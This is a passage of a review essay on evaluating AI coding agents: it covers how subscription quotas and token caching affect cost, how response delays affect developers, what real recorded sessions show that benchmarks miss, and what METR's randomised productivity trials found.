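| Assistant B | 5 | 92% | 92% |

A benchmark that allows five turns would rank A first, but A could need 50 units to achieve that result. The subscriber does better with B, although B takes more work: the developer has to send an average of 2.3 messages within the quota, compared with 1.4 for A.

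The calculation assumes that turns are independent, so a failed attempt makes the next one neither easier nor harder, which is rarely true in practice. At the other extreme, each assistant would fix certain faults on the first turn and never fix the others. Extra turns would then add nothing, and A would win by 60% to 40% under any quota that covers at least one turn of each assistant.

The calculation also assumes that every turn uses the same amount of the allowance. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* warned in May 2026 that messages in extended sessions use significantly more of it. Suppose each turn's usage rose by a quarter of the first turn's usage. A would then have enough allowance for one turn and B for three, and their chances would drop to 60% and 78%.

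### How a turn uses up a quota

Most of the tokens in a long turn are earlier conversation that the harness resends at each step. Providers keep recent prompts in a cache and charge much less for the cached part. OpenAI publishes the formula for its business plans:

credits = (new input × input rate) + (cached input × cached rate) + (output × output rate)

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cost 200 credits per million new input tokens, 10 per million cached input tokens and 1,000 per million output tokens. A turn with 40 steps and about 50,000 cached tokens per step would use about 2 million cached tokens. If it also used 100,000 new input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, each of the three parts would cost 20 credits, for a total of 60. Without caching, the same turn would cost 440 credits. On GPT-6.2 Sol, the turn with caching would cost 15 credits, the top of the 2 to 15 range that OpenAI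 calls typical for that model.

The cached prompt expires after a period of inactivity, so a pause can make the next message more expensive. The user also pays for turns that fail. OpenAI says a task can use up allowance even if Codex makes a mistake or doesn't finish.

### The parts of a wait

For a session of N turns, let w_i be the assistant's working time in turn i, and let u_i be the time the user then takes to notice the result, review it and write the next message.

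session time = (w_1 + u_1) + (w_2 + u_2) + … + (w_N + u_N)

Suppose one assistant needs two turns of six minutes and another needs five turns of two minutes. The second assistant works for less time (10 minutes against 12), but the user has to come back to it five times. If the user spends five minutes after each turn, the first session takes 22 minutes and the second takes 35. Fast replies also don't help if the code is poor, and GPT 5.3 Spark was fast but weak in SlopCodeBench.

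The time to first output is part of w_i. It determines how soon the user sees a sign of progress, but it can be short even when the turn is long. *SLA-Awareness for AI-assisted coding* (2025) describes the time to first output as crucial for completing or generating code, and the total time as critical for restructuring or summarising it. For a coding agent that edits files for ten minutes, the total time probably matters more, because the developer can't test the change until the turn ends.

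### How delay affects developers

Most of the field evidence comes from suggestions that appear while a developer types, where delays are fractions of a second. Meta's early report *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) found that developers were happy with delays of 300 to 500 milliseconds but not with more than a second, and that they accepted fewer suggestions as the delay grew. Meta's *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024) reports that developers often never saw long suggestions, because these could take over two seconds to generate and the next keystroke canceled them.

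Small improvements in speed may not matter, though. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), GitHub randomly assigned users to an editor with or without a built-in delay of 200 milliseconds. Removing the delay made suggestions appear 8.9% sooner on average but did not significantly change their quality or how regularly people used them, and GitHub kept the delay.

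A longer delay can raise the acceptance rate. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions shown without a delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to their behaviour. The three phases ran one after the other, so other changes could have contributed. A higher rate also doesn't mean that the suggestions helped more, because waiting for a pause in typing removes suggestions the developer would have ignored. This raises the percentage even if the number accepted stays the same.

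In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each answer from GPT-4o. The participants wrote slogans, brainstormed and gave advice, but didn't program. The delay had no clear effect on how often they wrote prompts or copied text. But people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many took a pause as a sign that the model was deliberating, although some became frustrated by long waits. User ratings are therefore an unreliable measure of quality when the assistants being compared respond at different speeds.

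Coding agents can keep a developer waiting for minutes. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) studied what people do during such waits. Participants who left the agent's tab had to keep track of both the agent and their other work, because the agent might finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. A tool designed to occupy them during the wait seemed to reduce the time they spent away from the tab. Each participant had only one task in the study, but four said they ran several agents at once in their own work.

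Waiting for an AI assistant may take up little of a developer's day. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) analysed screen recordings of work on 44 issues and found that developers using AI spent about 4% of their time waiting for it. One said the wait was never more than about 20 seconds, while another waited a couple of minutes for larger changes. These tools are now old, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps per request could leave a developer waiting much longer.

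None of these studies shows how an agent's delay changes the share of programming tasks that developers complete. Acceptance, attention and ratings are only indirect evidence.

### Limits on four products

The next table covers plans for individuals and summarises the companies' own pages: Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* and its page on the Pro plan, OpenAI's guide to Codex usage, Cursor's *Models & Pricing* and GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*.

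| Product and date | Included use | Options when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Five-hour and weekly limits on Pro ($20 a month) and Max ($100, five times Pro's use). Max has a separate weekly limit for Fable models | Wait, upgrade or buy usage credits |
| Codex, December 2026 | Five-hour and weekly limits on Plus. The Pro plans have an allowance but no five-hour limit | Wait, use a saved reset, or buy a reset or credits |
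| Cursor, November 2026 | A weekly pool for Cursor's own models on paid plans ($8 to $200 a month). Other companies' models cost extra from the first request | Wait, upgrade or use prepaid credit |
| GitHub Copilot, June 2026 | Monthly credits worth $15, $70 or $200 on plans that cost $10, $39 or $100 | Wait for the next month, upgrade or pay for more |

In an open Claude Code session, the assistant can wait for the usage limit to reset and then continue the interrupted task. According to Cursor's *Usage and limits*, unused allowance doesn't accumulate, so a developer can't save allowance from a quiet week for a large job.

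These allowances are hard to translate into finished tasks. OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to the much smaller GPT-6 Luna. SWE-Interact sessions usually had about seven user messages or more, so a subscriber at the low end of Astra's range couldn't finish one session before the reset, while a subscriber at the high end could finish several. Copilot's credits are easier to compare with a benchmark's costs because each is worth one cent. GPT 5.5 averaged $9.84 per SWE-Interact session, so the monthly credits in Copilot's cheapest paid plan would cover about one and a half sessions if the token prices were the same.

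### When the limits or the service change

A comparison between subscriptions can go out of date without any new model. Several changes in 2026 affected how much work a plan covered:

- In May, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on most paid plans and ended a reduction at peak hours for Pro and Max. From 13 May to 31 August, Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* also raised weekly limits by 50%.
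- Until the end of May, GitHub limited Copilot use per session and per week. On 1 June, GitHub (2026) moved all plans to credits.
- In the autumn, OpenAI lowered the allowance on its $200 plan without changing the price. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributes the change to more efficient models. Existing subscribers kept the old allowance until 29 October.

The quality of the service can change too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints from March and April 2026 to three product changes. One of these, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Users said the assistant had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

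On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour, so that resuming would be faster. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted reasoning again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also kept the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users' quotas ran out faster than expected. A developer who waited several hours for a quota to reset could easily have triggered the bug and then used up the new quota faster. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

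The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction for the model to keep its messages short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

None of this affected the API, the paid service through which other software calls the models. An evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 through the API with a separate harness would have missed the worse results that subscribers got from the same model in Claude Code. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. A score for a coding product therefore needs a date, a product version and an effort setting as well as the model's name.

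### What Artificial Analysis measures

The research company Artificial Analysis publishes time, token use and cost alongside scores for coding agents. Its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* combines three equally weighted tests: a version of FrontierCode 2.0 with 132 tasks, 66 tasks in a command-line terminal and 124 technical questions about code. Each agent attempts every task three times, and its score for each test is the average.

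Time per task is how long the agent ran, excluding environment setup and grading. This makes it a fair measure of the agent's speed, but not of how long a developer would be busy. Token counts separate new input, cached input and output. Cost per task is the price of those tokens at current API rates, including discounts for cached input.

The average cost per task includes failed attempts, so an agent that gives up early can look cheap. Dividing this average by the success rate gives the cost per success. An agent that costs $2 per task and succeeds 40% of the time costs $5 per success, while one that costs $4 per task and succeeds 90% of the time costs about $4.44.

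Neither figure shows what a subscriber can finish. Artificial Analysis notes that many people use coding agents through subscriptions and that its costs don't represent those plans. A plan's quota may also count use differently from the API. On OpenAI's $500 plan, the fastest mode uses the included allowance at eight times the standard rate but purchased credits at six times. In Cursor, a task on one of the company's own models comes out of the weekly pool, while a task with the same API cost on a Claude model requires prepaid credit. A large job can also exhaust a five-hour limit even if the subscriber has hardly used the weekly allowance.

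No published study appears to isolate the effect of quotas on how much work developers complete. An evaluator could estimate it by recording, after each turn, how much quota had been used and whether the code passed its tests. The evaluator could then use the same sessions to calculate the success rate for any smaller quota, as in the 20-unit example but without assuming that turns are independent. The estimate could be wrong because developers who know they are running low may switch to a cheaper model, write longer requests or stop asking for small corrections.

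## What real coding sessions contain that benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks also leave out much of what developers do when no quota limits them. A benchmark task needs a written description and a result that can be checked, while a developer at work can ask a vague question, edit the code by hand or drop the task. Recordings of real sessions and trials with real developers show how common these behaviors are.

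### SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* collects sessions from developers who have installed Entire, an open-source tool that records their work with coding agents. When a developer saves changes to the project's history (a commit), Entire links the transcript to that commit and records who wrote each line. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages from over 700 public repositories.

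In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the total, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. Many interruptions came just as the agent was about to carry out a plan it had finished. The simulated users in SWE-Interact and SWE-Together can't interrupt at that point.

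The labelling instructions also count a change of mind as a correction, such as when a user decides to skip the tests after all, so the labels don't show that half of all turns failed. A small language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human annotators on whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 cases.

The researchers measure how much of the agents' code users kept in two ways:

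- Share of all output kept = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote
- Share of net output kept = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left when the agent finished

Suppose an agent writes 110 lines, 10 of which replace lines it wrote earlier, leaving 100. The developer then deletes 30 of those and rewrites 5. The 65 surviving lines are 59% of everything the agent wrote and 65% of what remained after its own revisions. The real figures are 59.4% and 65.4%.

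A line that a user keeps isn't necessarily good, and a deleted line may have been useful as a draft. But in a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form. The share of all output kept was 44.3% in the first release, in April 2026, and 15 points higher in the later one. This rise is poor evidence that agents improved, because the number of repositories more than tripled between the releases and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

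The next table divides the sessions by who wrote the committed code. In "vibe coding" sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of it. Costs and times are medians per 100 committed lines.

| Who wrote the code | Share of sessions (%) | Agent output kept (%) | Cost | Minutes | New security warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 25.0 | – | $1.33 | 7.6 | 0.12 |
| Both | 33.9 | 55.9 | $0.92 | 5.5 | 0.15 |
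| Agent (vibe coding) | 41.1 | 65.0 | $2.71 | 10.7 | 0.47 |

Vibe coding cost about three times as much per line as shared work, partly because the cost covers only the agent's tokens, while the line count includes everything the developer typed. A developer who writes half of the code by hand therefore roughly halves the cost per line. The times leave out work before or after the session. Users kept more of the agent's output when vibe coding, perhaps because the code was better or because they checked it less.

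The security column counts warnings from Semgrep, a static scanner, that appeared after a commit but not before it. Vibe-coded commits added nearly four times as many warnings per line as the developers' own commits. However, a third of all the warnings came from one rule, which flags build scripts that refer to outside components by a label that can later point to different code. That is a risk to the build process rather than a vulnerability in the program.

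The rate for all commits is 0.13, barely above the rate for developer-only commits. If that figure covers the same commits as the table, vibe-coded commits can contain at most about 6% of the added lines, so the developer-only commits must be very large. Any generated or copied files in those developer-only commits would lower their rate, so the true difference in security could be smaller than the table suggests.

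The users in SWE-chat are volunteers who try new tools early and work in public repositories, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. The dataset leaves out sessions that never led to a commit. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at an average of 73.2 out of 100. If missing sessions that users abandoned made up 20% of all sessions, and each scored zero, the overall average would be 58.6.

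### What developers ask for

Slinko and colleagues analysed 4,782 sessions, with about 14,000 user messages, from people using JetBrains' development tools. About half of the sessions (50.9%) contained a single message, and 33% contained at least three. A test with one request therefore matches about half of these sessions in number of messages, but the request is probably too detailed, since users' first messages averaged 31 words and a SWE-bench issue averages 195.

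In the sessions with at least three messages, bug fixes made up 25.9% of messages and new features 18.9%. The rest included general programming questions (9.7%), questions about the project's own code (6.1%), planning, code review, refactoring and requests to run something. Users also switched between these types of message within a session. In SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, bug fixes and new features make up 93.8% of tasks.

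Slinko and colleagues argue against simply copying the JetBrains mix in a benchmark, because the same classifier found a visibly different mix in each of three public collections, including SWE-chat. They conclude that no single mix is realistic for everyone, and that evaluators should say which users a test represents, measure what those users do and match it. The exact percentages are uncertain, since three classifier models agreed on only 76.1% of the labels and there was no human-labelled set to check them against. But the argument depends only on the differences between collections, which are less sensitive to such errors.

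*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compares the reference solutions of 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite both consist mainly of bug fixes, but the fixes differ in how widely they spread through the project, how much code they add relative to what they remove, and how much other code depends on the parts they change. A team that mostly changes shared components could learn little from a benchmark of small local fixes, even if both kinds of work are called bug fixing.

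Some kinds of user requests are harder to include in a benchmark than others. Slinko and colleagues added questions about the code to their benchmark, SWE-TaskFlow, because a judge can compare the answers with a reference. They consider it an open problem how to check a plan or a code review automatically.

Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied more of this behaviour in 11,579 Cursor and GitHub Copilot sessions that developers had saved in public repositories as part of their ordinary work. A language model labelled all 74,998 messages by purpose, giving some more than one label.

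| Purpose of the message | Share of messages (%) |
|---|---|
| Change or refine existing code | 24.8 |
| Report a failure | 24.0 |
| Ask a question or seek advice | 19.2 |
| Redirect code that runs but misses the intent | 7.2 |
| Ask for something new | 5.9 |
| Tell the assistant to continue | 5.5 |
| Ask for a check of code or output | 4.0 |

Benchmarks concentrate on requests for something new and reports of failures. Unlike the failure reports in benchmarks, those in real sessions usually described a symptom or included a pasted error log, and developers left the diagnosis to the assistant. A third of all messages had 50 characters or fewer. One was just "Nope, still gray," which the assistant could interpret only by using earlier context to identify what should have changed colour.

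Many developers also continued the same task in a new session, apparently to give the assistant a fresh start. A test that treats each session as a complete task misses this.

Most of these repositories were small personal projects. Two thirds had a single contributor, and the median project had 15 commits. The recordings run from September 2024 to March 2026. They exclude command-line agents such as Claude Code, which work more independently. But SWE-chat's users often pushed back against Claude Code, so more independence doesn't seem to have removed the need for corrections.

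### When the user edits the code

In all the tests described so far, the user can only send messages. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng et al., 2026) found that users changed files themselves in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions. An assistant that relies on its earlier reading of a file may therefore be wrong about what the file contains now.

SWE-Touch tests how assistants cope with a user's edit that conflicts with the task:

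1. Three models attempt each task, and the researchers note which code they read and changed.
2. A separate agent writes a small, plausible edit to that code, averaging seven lines on SWE-bench Verified tasks.
3. The harness checks that the edit alone doesn't solve the task and that the reference solution fails when combined with it.
4. During the test, the harness applies the edit when the assistant reaches that code and sends a message saying that the user made it. It can do this up to three times.

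On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the edits lowered the resolve rate by an average of 7.7 points across nine models. The next table shows five of those models.

| Model | No edit (%) | Conflicting edit (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 |

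MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place to eighth. Helpful edits that did not solve the task changed the average across seven of the models by only 0.1 points, so the interruption itself did little harm. In 63.3% of the failures the researchers examined, the conflicting code was still there at the end. When Opus 4.8 failed, it had usually removed or revised the edit, but often put something wrong in its place.

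Users edited code in 59.0% of the sessions, but nobody has counted how many of those edits conflicted with the task. Conflicts are probably much rarer, since the researchers had to design their edits to be wrong. The scoring is also questionable, because an assistant passes if it overwrites the user's code without asking and fails if it keeps the edit. A real user who has just changed a function may well want it left alone. Often the best response would be to point out the conflict and ask, but an assistant scored only on its final code gets no credit for that.

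### Turning recorded work into tests

SessionFarmer, a system from November 2026, converts recorded sessions into tasks that an assistant can attempt alone. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts with 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat. The system groups commits made close together in time in the same session, and a language model removes conversations unrelated to the code. The system then divides each group into pieces of work with one goal each. For each piece, AI agents rebuild the software environment, write a task description from the whole conversation, and write hidden tests.

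The system runs the usual check of the tests against the code before and after the change, and also requires them to fail on altered versions of the developer's final code that each break one requirement. Another agent then attempts the task, and the system revises the tests if they seem to pass or fail its code incorrectly.

This process produced only 242 tasks, drawn from at most about 280 of the sessions. It excluded sessions because of their licence or file format, and also those that led to changes of under 100 lines, touched only documentation, or needed passwords or special hardware. These filters remove much of what made the recordings valuable, including quick fixes, questions and work on live services.

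SessionFarmer also leaves out the conversation, merging all the requirements still in force into one description that averages 374 words. In 87.6% of the tasks from the public and company recordings, some of those requirements came from messages after the first. Suppose the shop's developer had asked for refunds in a separate file and later decided to put them in the same one. The task would mention only the final choice, so it couldn't test whether an assistant can undo the earlier work. The tasks are still useful because they test assistants on real projects and goals. Four developers audited tasks built from their own company's sessions and accepted every task description they reviewed.

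Kimi K3 in the Codex harness did best among 12 combinations of model and harness, solving 39.3% of the tasks per attempt. The true figure may well be higher, because the tests reject some correct solutions. Lu and colleagues audited 30 tasks whose tests the system had revised, using GPT-6 Astra as the judge. The revised tests still rejected 34% of the correct solutions by one model and 49% of those by another. These tasks had the most troublesome tests, so the error rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower.

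### Trials with developers

None of these recordings shows how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR tried to find out with a randomised trial in early 2025. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had known for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

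Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had saved them time. Their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. This is still good evidence that people judge their own speed badly, though it is weak evidence about current tools.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second METR trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part before (uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

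Becker and colleagues consider the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

The missing tasks can change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without it and two with it. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial finds no effect, although AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20. That saving is real only if the developer would have done the two long tasks without AI. METR (2026) tried to separate real savings from work that would not otherwise have been done by asking 349 technical workers about the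 value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of value were only 1.4 to 2 times as high.

METR has since tried two other methods. In one, a language model estimated how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members would have taken without AI (METR, 2026). The estimated speed-up ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but the author believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

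METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) asked every participant to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had an AI model, nobody had to decline to take part for fear of working without one. However, the study covers only one task and doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

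### What people add to the measurement

A trial can time the whole job, including the time a person spends reading and correcting the code. Benchmarks usually stop before that, even though METR's reviews found that code that passes can still need repairs. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records from 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. After companies adopted coding agents, developers produced more code, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Only part of the extra code turned into extra software. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at these companies could have contributed to the results.

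Developers also learn over time which tasks an assistant handles well and how much they need to check its work, while a simulated user starts every session with the same instructions. The returning developers in METR's second trial may have done better partly because of this learning. Better tools and the missing tasks could also explain the change, and the trial can't separate these three explanations. To measure learning, researchers would have to follow the same people over several months and compare them with people who had just started.

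Real users also give up, whereas a benchmark session usually ends because of a rule or a limit. A user may lose patience after the second failed repair and write the function by hand, and whether that happens depends on the assistant's tone and speed as well as its code. In METR's second trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Averaging only the finished tasks leaves out the hardest ones and makes working without AI look faster than it was.

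### Whether fixed benchmarks are still necessary

Defenders of fixed benchmarks can reply that a real session happens only once. A developer who has solved a problem with one assistant already knows the answer when trying another. Developers also choose which assistant to use for which job, so a model that people save for their hardest problems may look worse in recordings than one they use for small changes. A fixed task avoids both problems. METR's survey report similarly describes benchmarks as standardised, easy to replicate and cheap to rerun with changes, and contrasts them with observational data, which is subject to selection effects, and trials, which are very expensive.

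This is a strong reason to compare models on fixed tasks, especially when a new model appears every few weeks and a trial takes months, but a weaker reason not to study people. Medical researchers can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point either, so they assign treatments at random and compare groups. METR did the same with developers in its study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. The main obstacle is that such studies need many people, because developers differ from one another far more than two runs of a model do.

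Results can vary between runs even when the tasks are fixed. When Lu and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness three times on each SessionFarmer task, 22.8% of the sets of three runs included both a pass and a failure. More runs reduce this uncertainty, but they don't fix a benchmark that includes tasks nobody would ask for or a user who never edits a file.

Slinko and colleagues suggest combining a core of fixed sessions, matched to a particular group of users, with smaller tests in which the user reacts to the assistant. A team could build the core from its own recordings, as SessionFarmer does, and then time a few of its developers on new work to see whether the higher-scoring model saves them time.
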